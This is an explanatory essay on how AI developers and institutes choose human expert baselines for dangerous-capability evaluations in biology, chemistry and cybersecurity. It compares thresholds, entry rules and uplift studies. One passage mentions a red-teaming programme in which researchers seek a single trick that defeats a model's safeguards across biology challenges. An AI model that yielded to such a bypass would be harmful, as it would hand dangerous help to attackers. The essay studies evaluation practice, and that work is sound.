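# Who counts as an expert in dangerous capability baselines

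## What an expert baseline is and how it is used

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a dangerous virus or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies run these tests on new models and publish the results in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany a release. Government institutes and non-profit groups run them too. Many of the results are scores, and evaluators often have human specialists take the same test to help interpret them. The specialists' score, or the time they need for the task, is the expert baseline. A person who takes the test to provide this comparison is called a baseliner.

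Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a recent practice. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and used the term "dangerous capabilities" only for the former. They listed nine abilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, acquiring weapons, and building new AI systems. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), evaluators at that time mostly named an unwanted behaviour and then tried to draw it out of the model by hand, using improvised methods. Fixed sets of questions with numerical scores have since become common, and interpreting those scores requires a baseline to compare them with.

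Whether a capability is dangerous depends on a threat model, meaning an account of who might do the harm, by what route and with what help from the AI. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for this kind of testing, makes the threat model part of the definition of a dangerous capability. Advice on rescuing a failed cell culture is everyday help for a graduate student, but it becomes a worry if it also gets someone with bad intentions and little training past a step where they would otherwise have got stuck. The fear is that a skill only trained people have today will stop being scarce, so trained people are the natural comparison.

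### Why a score needs people beside it

Two laboratory tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show the difficulty of interpreting scores without an expert baseline. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 short-answer questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and the result of carrying it out, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. Astra scored 41%. TroubleshootingBench has 156 similar questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. Astra scored 48%. From these scores alone, a reader would probably conclude that the model is a mediocre laboratory adviser, a little better on the unpublished material.

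OpenAI had scientists take both tests. The 19 who took ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their 80th percentile score was 54%. The 12 who took TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, also had PhDs, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%. Astra's raw scores on the two tests differ by seven percentage points, but it scored below the experts' 80th percentile on ProtocolQA and clearly above it on TroubleshootingBench.

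A model's raw score depends on its ability, but also on the difficulty of the questions, the strictness of the grading and the answer format. People who take the same test face the same difficulty, so the model's score can be usefully compared with theirs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that human performance is also steadier over time than the score of the latest AI system, which the next release will overtake.

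Some human baselines use the general population rather than experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. An expert baseline needs the same matched conditions but a different sample. A representative sample is suited to measuring how close AI has come to human ability in general, but most adults have never worked in a virology laboratory, so a model could beat them at virology and still be useless to anyone who wanted to do virology work.

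In software, the baseline is often the time a human expert would need to complete a task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the most advanced systems can independently complete software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. This kind of baseline also depends on who the experts are, though less visibly, because the same task would count as shorter with a faster expert.

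OpenAI uses these comparisons when it assigns each model a risk level. A model is rated "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Four laboratory tests inform that rating, and OpenAI took the threshold for each from human experts.

| Test | What OpenAI took from the experts | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as successes |
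|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Estimate of the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Consensus of the experts | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because Astra declines some questions it might have answered correctly. With that adjustment Astra passes three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. Different expert scores could have changed that count. The thresholds also differ in kind. An 80th percentile is the score of one fairly strong expert, while a consensus baseline uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which is usually harder to beat. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a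 "consensus expert baseline", but the Astra report calls the same 54% an 80th percentile, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

### The jobs that experts do

Taking the test is only one of the jobs that specialists have in an evaluation, and the others come with different demands.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with a PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had personally used. They then built three questions from each procedure by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failure that followed. Other experts reviewed the questions. The 12 baseliners who later answered them were independent, which was practically necessary because a person who had planted an error in a procedure would easily find it.

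If the answers are free text, someone also has to decide which ones are right. Expert graders score answers or plans but do not take the test themselves. Evaluators often give this job to another AI model and have specialists check a sample of its marks. Red-teamers attack the model by hand to get it to reveal what it is supposed to withhold. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI opened a programme in which selected researchers look for a single trick that defeats the model's safeguards across a series of biology challenges. This takes skill at manipulating language models, which an eminent virologist may lack and someone with no laboratory experience may have.

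Experts also advise on where to set a threshold. One of the newer tests in the Astra report has the model predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold for this test after internal discussions and a survey of 14 external experts, so it reflects opinion about what would be worrying rather than a score those experts achieved. OpenAI also sorted the hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 into high-school, collegiate and professional difficulty, based on the judgement of its in-house cybersecurity expert. A model that solves the professional challenges has solved problems that one specialist thought would need a professional. That result is useful, but it doesn't compare the model with professionals who tried the challenges.

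Being good at one of these jobs does not make someone good at another. A professor who left the laboratory bench fifteen years ago may still recognise a sound experimental plan, and so grade well, but do badly on questions that depend on recent hands-on work. Writing questions and answering them are also different skills. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a virology test that the non-profit made. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Each answer key was the consensus of a few virologists, so a small group of experts can be reliable even when individual experts are not.

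In the Astra report alone, "expert" refers to people who wrote questions, people who reviewed them, people who took the tests, the 14 who answered a survey, and those who led the hands-on cyber assessments. A test can be written and reviewed by experts and still have no expert baseline. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the qualifications of rubric writers, graders and baseliners separately. They note that even for baseliners the term leaves much room for interpretation, since it may include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat.

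### Expert baselines and uplift studies

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance over what they could do with existing tools such as web search. It is often a randomised trial in which one group works with the AI and the other works without it. The participants are usually novices, and any experts involved usually only grade the participants' work.

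Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch with an AI model as with the internet alone. That ratio includes no expert scores, although judging whether a protocol is feasible takes expertise. AISI also reports that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Here the experts are the baseline, so the figure depends on which experts the institute recruited.

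Poor recruitment distorts an expert baseline more than an uplift study. In an uplift study, both groups normally come from the same pool, so if the recruits are less able than the evaluator had hoped, the groups with and without the AI both start from a lower level. The comparison between them remains largely valid, though it then applies to less able people. In an expert baseline, the recruits are compared with the AI system itself, so any weakness in them makes the system look more capable relative to experts than it is.

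Evaluators use expert baselines, even though the worry is about novices, largely because they save time. Once the experts' scores exist, an evaluator can compare every new model with them without recruiting anybody. OpenAI used the same figures of 54% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for Astra in September. However, a mistake in the choice of experts also carries over from one model to the next. Another argument links expert baselines to the risk from novices. OpenAI supposes that a main obstacle for a would-be attacker is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing the work. A model that troubleshoots as well as an expert might then take the place of the expert a novice lacks.

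A reasonable objection is that a novice may fail to describe the problem properly or to carry out good advice. SecureBio partly agrees but replies that manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where the lack of expert help is the obstacle. An expert baseline cannot settle whether novices can use a model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory uplift studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

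### What a weak or a strong group does to the result

The choice of baseliners can change how dangerous a model looks, even when the model and the questions stay the same. If the baseliners are worse at the task than the experts they are meant to represent, the model easily beats their scores and looks more dangerous than it is. If they are unusually good, the model falls short of their scores and looks safer than it is.

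Excellent scientists make a weak group if the questions fall outside their specialty, or if they are tired and badly paid and rush their answers. An evaluator can also assemble a strong group unintentionally, for instance by asking colleagues to recommend somebody really good. Small groups make these distortions worse. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best scores, so one exceptional volunteer can shift it.

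The error is hard to detect from the scores alone, because a low expert score may mean either that the test is hard or that the experts were the wrong ones. For example, the UK's AISI puts the average score of biology PhD holders on its biology questions at 40–50%, but gives 38% as its expert baseline. For that baseline it accepted PhD holders or equivalent professionals, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. The wider rule may have let in people who knew less laboratory biology, or the two figures may come from different rounds of testing. Only information about the people tested could show which explanation is right.

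A weak baseline group errs on the safe side to a degree, since a false alarm leads to unneeded safeguards and to the model refusing to help with some legitimate research, while false reassurance could do much more harm. But if every model outperforms the group, the comparison soon stops distinguishing between models, and people learn to ignore the warnings.

### The decisions an evaluator has to take

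The published cases come from biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research and persuasion. These fields certify skill in very different ways (a doctorate is an obvious starting point in virology, and there is no obvious one in persuasion), but the evaluator faces much the same decisions in all of them, in roughly this order:

1. Whom should the baseliners stand for? This group is the reference population, and "working virologists" and "the best hackers a government could hire" would lead to quite different tests.
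2. What must a person have done to be admitted? The entry rule may be a degree, a job or a number of years.
3. How closely must a person's own field fit the task? This is the specialty match, and it matters most where a single discipline contains many separate crafts.
4. Where will the people come from? The recruiting channel may be a contractor, a professional network, a conference or a competition ranking, and each brings selection effects, which are differences between the people who end up in the sample and the reference population.
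5. Whose scores count? An evaluator can screen the recruits first, and can then use their average, a high percentile, or the best human attempt on each task, which gives a best-attempt baseline.
6. How much should the evaluator publish about the people, so that an outsider can tell a hard test from a weak group?

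## Deciding which experts a test should stand for

Evaluators who report that a model outperformed human experts are making a claim about a whole population of experts, but they often don't say which one. McCaslin and colleagues cite model reports that rate a system "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Readers cannot tell from such a report whether the model matches laboratory technicians or heads of institutes.

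### Four groups a baseline could represent

One possible reference population is advisers of the kind a novice attacker lacks, who can work out from a muddled description what went wrong and explain the remedy to a beginner. If a model does as well as these advisers, the evaluator can claim that it advises a novice about as well as a knowledgeable friend would. The evaluator would recruit people a novice could conceivably reach, such as doctoral students, technicians and junior researchers. The test would also have to include muddled descriptions, because tidy questions written by other experts don't test the ability to interpret a beginner's account of a problem.

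The typical working professional is a simpler target. An evaluator who chooses it is claiming that the model performs about as well as the average person who does this work for a living, which would mean that the skill is no longer confined to people who trained for it. To support that claim, the evaluator needs a representative sample of the profession, including its mediocre members, because volunteers from famous laboratories represent only those laboratories.

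Leading specialists are the few people who can do what their colleagues can't. A model that matches them can supply a skill that even a rich buyer would have trouble finding. Recruiting them differs from sampling a profession because the evaluator has to draw up a list of names, persuade busy people one at a time, and work with only a few scores.

In computer security, the group of interest may be skilled attackers who break into well-defended systems as criminals or for a government. If a model matches them, the evaluator can claim that it could take over skilled work in a real attack. These attackers don't respond to recruitment adverts, so evaluators have to use substitutes. These might be penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, or players in hacking competitions. Both groups work with permission and don't risk arrest, so they may have less practice at staying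 hidden.

Attackers who use chemical or biological weapons are rarer still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used the historical record instead of baseliners. In a database of past plots, 214 of the 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent ended in its use (about 55%), and 11 caused 100 or more casualties (about 3%). These rates served as thresholds for the estimated success of chemical attack plans that people had written with a model's help. But the record includes inept plotters as well as able ones, so a plan whose estimated success exceeds these rates is weak evidence about skilled attackers.

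### How the companies describe novices and experts

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for stronger precautions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of "world-leading specialists".

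Anthropic describes the novice in CB-1 but not an expert, so whoever runs a baseline for it has to define one. Either the adviser the novice lacks or the typical professional seems defensible. CB-2 specifies the expert, and neither of those groups fits its description.

OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry also concerns novices. In a comparison of company frameworks, Gupta and colleagues read the phrase "expert knowledge" in OpenAI's 2025 text as describing what the user gains access to, not how good the model's instruction has to be. They found that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework describes the attacker by resources instead of education. This changes which expert the attacker lacks, because an untrained person with money may be able to hire an ordinary professional and would then need a rarer kind of expert.

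The companies also set different upper limits on a novice's skill. Amazon's biology participants could have started a biology degree but not finished one, because the researchers thought that more skilled people could already plan an attack without the model. A biology graduate is therefore a novice by Anthropic's example but too skilled for Amazon's study. The adviser a graduate lacks would have to know much more than the adviser a first-year student lacks.

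Amazon, unusually, specifies the kind of expert a model should be compared with when the user is a novice. A model meets one of its criteria if its instruction is as accurate, clear and deep as that of an educator who has a PhD in the relevant field and experience teaching complex technical subjects to non-experts. Such an educator is very close to the adviser a novice lacks, and the criterion makes the ability to explain part of the expertise.

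Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the most exact reference population of all: the company's own research scientists and research engineers. A model can reach the threshold by being able to replace all of them at a cost within a factor of five.

### Whether the comparison groups fit the wording

That threshold's wording also matches the actual comparison most closely, since the people it names work for the evaluator. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers". But an outsider can't easily tell how good those engineers are, and the standard changes whenever the company hires.

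OpenAI's PhD scientists could represent either the adviser a beginner lacks or the working professional, although a threshold at their 80th percentile is closer to the performance of a strong professional than a typical one. Their degrees and laboratory experience are weak evidence of whether they could help a beginner.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2 separately, which makes sense because the two experts are so different. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, the model scored 57.4% on SecureBio's virology test, a CB-1 test, more than twice the expert virologists' average. Working virologists are a reasonable comparison for CB-1.

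The fit is looser for CB-2. According to the same summary, the model scored above the 75th percentile of the "top US ML-bio labor market", meaning people who apply machine learning to biology, on a test that involves predicting what biological sequences do. This appears to be the CB-2 test. Someone at that percentile is a strong professional, but a labour market is probably a larger and more ordinary group than the specialists Anthropic has in mind. The model also nearly matched leading experts, according to the summary, which is closer to CB-2's wording, but the skill tested is only one part of developing a weapon.

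Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 have depended more on expert judgement than on scores of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold, which it paraphrased as functionally replacing "rare expert talent". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees but finds that most of the case rests on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Those three may be specialists of the required rank, but they are a small sample, and they judged the model's help rather than setting a score for it to beat.

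The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar material from the card for the next model. Participants used Mythos 5.2 to produce technical reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15-day figure resembles an expert baseline, but nobody did the work, and the estimate depends on whom the graders imagined doing it. A leading specialist might need a week for work that would take a recent graduate months. The blogger reasonably complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic can hardly choose that number before deciding whose performance it should represent.

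### From a threshold to an entry rule

The CB-2 threshold is a good example because Anthropic has specified more of it than is usual, yet an evaluator would still have to make major choices.

In Anthropic's example, the team receiving help has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes, so it already has competent professionals. A baseline made up of recent PhDs would only measure abilities the team already has. The evaluator needs people who can do what the team can't, so the reference population should be leading specialists.

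The number of such people is less clear. Anthropic says the "small number" means "hundreds", which could be hundreds in total or hundreds for each part of the job. The job includes designing, validating, formulating and disseminating the agent, and hardly anybody can be world-leading at all four. If there are 300 specialists in total, divided evenly among the four parts, each part has 75. If one in ten agrees to take the test, the evaluator gets seven or eight baseliners per part.

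Anthropic also specifies a comparison with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so strictly the specialists should take the test without newer models. Many of them will have got used to newer models in their daily work and may now be slower without them.

The phrase "world-leading" is the hardest to turn into a rule. The rules below are illustrations and don't come from Anthropic, but each is a fair reading of the phrase.

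| Meaning of "world-leading" | Reference population | Possible entry rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most respected | Senior academics at the top of their field | Three peers independently name the person among the best in the world | Some have done no practical work for years |
| Most accomplished | Heads of successful design projects in biotechnology or chemistry | The person has taken a new molecule or organism from design to a working product | Few will know about dissemination |
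| Most experienced with weapons | Current and former staff of state defence programmes | Ten years of work on assessing or countering such weapons | Secrecy limits what they can share, and their knowledge may be dated |

There would be little overlap between the three groups, and a model could plausibly beat one and lose to another.

Even with the experts chosen, it is unclear which of them the model has to match. Anthropic describes a team that would otherwise need to recruit *one* of these specialists. A real team would presumably take whoever was willing, who might be the least able of the hundreds. On this reading, the average specialist is a higher bar than the wording requires, and a best-attempt baseline is higher still.

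Small changes in a threshold's wording can matter as much as the choice of experts. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company documents, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. Under the newer wording, the model has to be able to replace the specialist, not just help. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged, with less confidence than for previous models, that it had not crossed CB-2. Under the earlier wording, the same finding might well have counted as crossing the threshold.

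### Typical experts or leading ones

One argument for using typical experts as the baseline is that even their help is hard for an attacker to get. Someone planning an attack alone could not recruit a world authority, and probably could not recruit a competent graduate student either, because most people with the skill would refuse or go to the police. A model only as good as an ordinary professional, but available at any hour to anyone who can get past its safeguards, would already be a new kind of help. There are also enough typical experts for an evaluator to sample them properly.

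Ordinary professionals can do badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with danger. The virologists who scored low on SecureBio's questions presumably still do successful research, where they can ask colleagues and repeat experiments. A model that beats their score is not necessarily as useful as one of them.

Amazon's results give this reply some support. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological, all well above the study's 10% threshold. But Gupta and colleagues found that the model materially improved what novices could plan, compared with internet access alone, only in the radiological domain. Evidently a model can give expert-level instruction without giving a novice real help, at least for plans on paper, which are all the study could examine.

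Comparing a model with leading experts guards against calling it superhuman too early. In a field where the best people are far ahead of the average, "better than experts" may only mean better than average experts, but journalists and ministers are likely to read it as better than the best. A baseline set by leading experts also stays useful for longer, because new models don't all beat it at once.

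A model can be dangerous long before it is superhuman. If the threshold is set at the level of the top experts in a field, the test will flag a model only after it has passed the level at which it could rescue a beginner's failed experiment. That delay creates false reassurance, which is the more harmful of the two errors.

Whether to use typical experts or leading specialists depends on the threshold. For a threshold about novices, such as CB-1, typical experts seem the better choice, provided the evaluator claims at most that the model matches a typical virologist on these questions. For CB-2, only leading specialists are suitable, even if few agree to take part. An evaluator who can afford to test both groups should publish their scores separately, because a model that scores between the two groups requires a different response from one that outscores everyone.

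### Different experts on the same hazard

People of equal standing can also be expert in different things. Suppose a beginner's culture of a harmful bacterium keeps dying. A good teacher, who may not have grown that organism for years, would notice that the beginner has misunderstood how to keep the equipment sterile and would explain it in simple terms. A bench scientist might recognise the problem from the look of the flask but be unable to explain how. A weapons specialist might be no help with the culture but would have a view on whether it could harm large numbers of people, a question the other two have had no reason to study.

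Teachers are a suitable baseline for a test of explanations, bench scientists for troubleshooting questions, and weapons specialists for assessments of whole attack plans. A model may match one of these groups without coming close to the others.

The criterion in Amazon's study is about an educator, but the technical graders did not need teaching experience. They qualified through a finished or nearly finished doctorate in the field, expertise in the weapons themselves or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of work at reactors. They can judge an instruction's accuracy and depth, but they are less well placed to judge whether a non-expert would find it clear, because they already understand the subject.

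Participants in the nuclear scenario had to plan how to acquire and smuggle material, not how to build a weapon. Gupta and colleagues note that no standard academic curriculum covers such planning. A retired customs investigator might be a better expert on it than a physicist. The study did have a second panel for this, made up of scholars of terrorism and organised crime and people with long careers in the military, intelligence or police.

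The two panels gave very different estimates for the same plans. For the biological plans that people wrote or revised with the model, the technical experts put the average likelihood of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the security experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower estimate, so the plans stayed below the study's 4% threshold. If only the security experts had graded them, the plans would have exceeded it.

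## Doctorates, practical work and years of experience as entry rules

An evaluator comparing a model with working virologists has to decide which applicants qualify. Nobody knows yet how well the applicants would do on the test, so the evaluator has to rely on what they can document, usually a degree, a job or years of experience. Because these are substitutes for ability, any rule based on them will admit some people who can't do the task and reject some who can.

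### Rules that evaluators have published

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an uplift study of GPT-4, set an early rule for who counted as an expert. Its 50 biology experts all had PhDs and professional experience in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical material. Another 50 participants were students, who needed only to have taken one university-level biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. All participants worked through five tasks covering the creation of a biological threat, from the first idea to the release.

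The entry rule for students set a minimum but apparently no maximum. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it drew no strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

The experts did not stand out as much as their credentials suggest. Very few people in either group scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for accuracy, except on the task about the initial idea. The experts were hardly faster, taking a median of 3.03 hours compared with the students' 3.16. On two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' level. The experts must have been ahead on those tasks without it, but by a margin small enough for a 2023 model to close.

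OpenAI's later biology tests use smaller groups. According to OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, the 19 baseliners for ProtocolQA, the test based on published procedures, had PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience, and their median score was 42%. Astra's 41% is about level with that median, a more favorable comparison than the one with the 54% threshold. One year is a low requirement, since it admits both a recent graduate and the head of a laboratory. SecureBio's virology test has the same one-year minimum.

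TroubleshootingBench tests hands-on knowledge, and its question writers had to have used the procedures themselves, a rule that OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats. For the 12 baseliners, however, the only qualification OpenAI gives is a PhD. Oddly, OpenAI states a laboratory requirement for the people who took the test on published procedures but not for those who took this test of practical knowledge, where it matters more. OpenAI may well have checked the 12 scientists' laboratory experience without mentioning it. But an outsider can't tell whether 36.4%, a figure OpenAI has used since its GPT-5 report of August 2025, is a good score for active bench scientists or for people who left the bench years ago.

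OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* presents a test of useful research skills. Its 173 question writers met a stricter standard, since all had both PhD-level training and work experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

The table compares these rules with two others. "Not given" means the published description has no such requirement, although the evaluator may have applied one.

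| Study | Role | Degree | Practical work | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-creation study, OpenAI | 50 expert participants | PhD | Professional wet-lab work | Not given |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI | 19 baseliners | PhD | Wet-lab work | More than 1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI | Question writers | PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering | Had used the procedures themselves | Not given |
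| TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI | 12 baseliners | PhD | Not given | Not given |
| LifeSciBench, OpenAI | 173 question writers | PhD-level training | Biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry | Not given |
| Biology questions, AISI | Baseliners | PhD, or an equivalent professional background | Biosecurity policy, for example | 4 or more in that example |
| Attack-planning study, Gupta and colleagues | Technical graders | Advanced or finished PhD, or one of the alternatives | Weapons expertise, or technical work at a reactor | Decades, for reactor work |
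| Attack-planning study, Gupta and colleagues | Operational graders | Advanced or finished PhD, or one of the alternatives | Peer-reviewed research, or military, intelligence or police work | Typically 10 or more, for the last of these |

OpenAI's rules mostly require both a degree and practical work, while Amazon's graders could qualify by any one of several routes. Requiring both produces a smaller and more uniform group, but it excludes a technician who has done the work for twenty years without a doctorate. Alternative routes admit that technician, but the group then contains people with quite different knowledge, and their average score may not be typical of any of them.

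None of the published rules has a time limit. Someone who last worked in a laboratory in 2010 could satisfy every requirement for ProtocolQA.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also accepts alternative qualifications. It lists several signs of a qualified evaluator, including a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. Developing an established evaluation method also counts, as does sufficient applied work in the field. These criteria are for the teams that run evaluations, so a company could satisfy them and still recruit unsuitable baseliners. For instance, someone who has designed a respected virology test may be unable to answer its questions.

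### Years as a label for difficulty

Evaluators also use years of experience to describe tasks. AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four difficulty levels, from beginner tasks to expert tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. AISI also reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

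The ten-year figure is less certain than it looks, because the UK government's announcement of the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the expert task as requiring "up to 10 years". Someone with six years of experience would fall short of AISI's description but could meet the government's. AISI's wording is probably more reliable because the institute ran the tests.

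Even when its wording is clear, a label that specifies years of experience is a judgement about who would be needed to solve the tasks. It becomes a measurement only if people with different amounts of experience attempt them. If practitioners with four years of experience solved the tasks as often as those with twelve, the label would be wrong, even if a specialist had chosen it carefully. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement as the level of a strong "mid-career research engineer". The same caution applies there, because mid-career engineers vary widely in skill.

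METR, a non-profit that times software professionals on tasks, describes its baseliners partly by their average experience. An average can mislead because it doesn't show how little experience the least experienced of them had.

### Amazon's rules for novices and experts

The most detailed published rules come from the Amazon study, in which Gupta and colleagues asked novices to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The rules required novices to know a little science but not too much, and graders to know a great deal.

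Each novice played an attacker with a given life story, target and budget. The budget was $7,500 in three domains and $75,000 in the nuclear one, where the attacker was a smuggler. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, then came back for four hours to revise their plans with the model. Another group planned without the model and did not return. The remaining participants had the model from the start. This design let the researchers separate the effect of using the model to write a plan from the effect of using it to improve one.

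The entry rule for novices had a floor and a ceiling in each domain:

| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree specialism in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished degree specialism in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience |
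| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished degree specialism in physics or a related field that included courses on radiation or nuclear science |
| Nuclear | None | No more than two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues set a minimum level of training because people with none could not act on technical instructions, so even a very capable model would add little to the danger they pose. They also set a maximum to exclude people whose existing ability could be mistaken for help from the model. The nuclear scenario needed no minimum because it involved smuggling, which introductory physics courses don't teach.

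Such a rule requires a lot of judgement. Courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not count towards the minimum biology requirement, although each is a life science. In chemistry and biology, "equivalent" experience could be professional or recreational, so someone had to decide how many years of recreational chemistry were equivalent to an unfinished degree.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors and other contacts, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their degrees, courses and use of language models, and the researchers then checked every registrant by hand. This left 527 usable participants, about one in four of those who registered and one in thirteen of those invited. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference.) The published figures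 don't separate people who failed the entry rule from people who dropped out, so they give only a rough idea of how many people the rule excluded.

The graders formed a technical panel and an operational panel, and each grader had to meet only one of the conditions listed for their panel in the table of published rules. For the technical panel, the researchers preferred but did not require PhDs in a field related to the weapon, such as organic chemistry for the chemical plans.

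The operational panel judged the non-scientific parts of the plans, including the chance that the police or security services would intervene. A doctorate or publications counted only if they concerned the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or other violent groups. A military, intelligence or police career counted only if it was related to terrorism or organised crime.

The paper lists 46 technical experts (12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear) and 32 operational experts. These add up to 78, but Gupta and colleagues report 67 people because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same. The two subjects draw on much the same knowledge. If the same 11 people were counted in both groups, the total is exactly 67.

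Because some experts graded both radiological and nuclear plans, an unusually harsh grader would have lowered the scores in both domains, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent. The shared experts also had more to read. Going by the published group sizes, the study produced about 340 radiological and nuclear plans, and two technical experts rated each one. If 11 people split that work evenly, each rated around 62 plans, about twice as many as a chemical or biological expert.

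To limit the influence of any one grader, Gupta and colleagues averaged scores from several experts. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and another expert joined them if they disagreed widely.

An advanced PhD student could join the technical panel as an expert, but the scale the graders used to rate the model's instruction classed work at the level of "a PhD student or teaching assistant" as only "Near Expert", one step below the level that the study treated as expert. Some graders may therefore have been judging whether the model had reached a level above their own on that scale. This need not have spoiled the ratings, because an advanced student can often recognise a good explanation without being able to give one. But the paper doesn't give the number of students on the panel or compare the scores given by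 graders who qualified by different routes. That comparison would show whether a reactor engineer and a physicist with a new doctorate apply the same standard.

### What a doctorate shows and what practice shows

The ethicist Bruce Weinstein's *What is an expert?* (1993) helps explain the difference between these routes. It distinguishes epistemic expertise, the ability to give strong justifications for claims in a field, from performative expertise, the ability to perform a skill well. A person may have both kinds or only one. A historian of music, for example, may be unable to play the violin.

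A doctorate is good evidence that someone once understood why things worked in one narrow area. The candidate had to learn the theory, design research, interpret the results and defend the conclusions to specialists. These abilities help a grader find the mistake in a plausible plan and explain why it is a mistake.

A doctorate is much weaker evidence that the person can do laboratory work today, because it doesn't show whether they ever did experiments or still do. Some biologists earn their doctorates entirely at a computer. Others stop doing experiments when they begin to run a research group, and write grant applications while their students learn the new equipment.

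People with doctorates can also lack tacit knowledge, which is seldom written down. A scientist may know, for example, that a published procedure works only with a longer pause than the paper gives. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, built a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. According to OpenAI, people outside the field should be unable to answer some of the questions, because doing so requires tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. Only people who have tried the procedure would know the answers to others.

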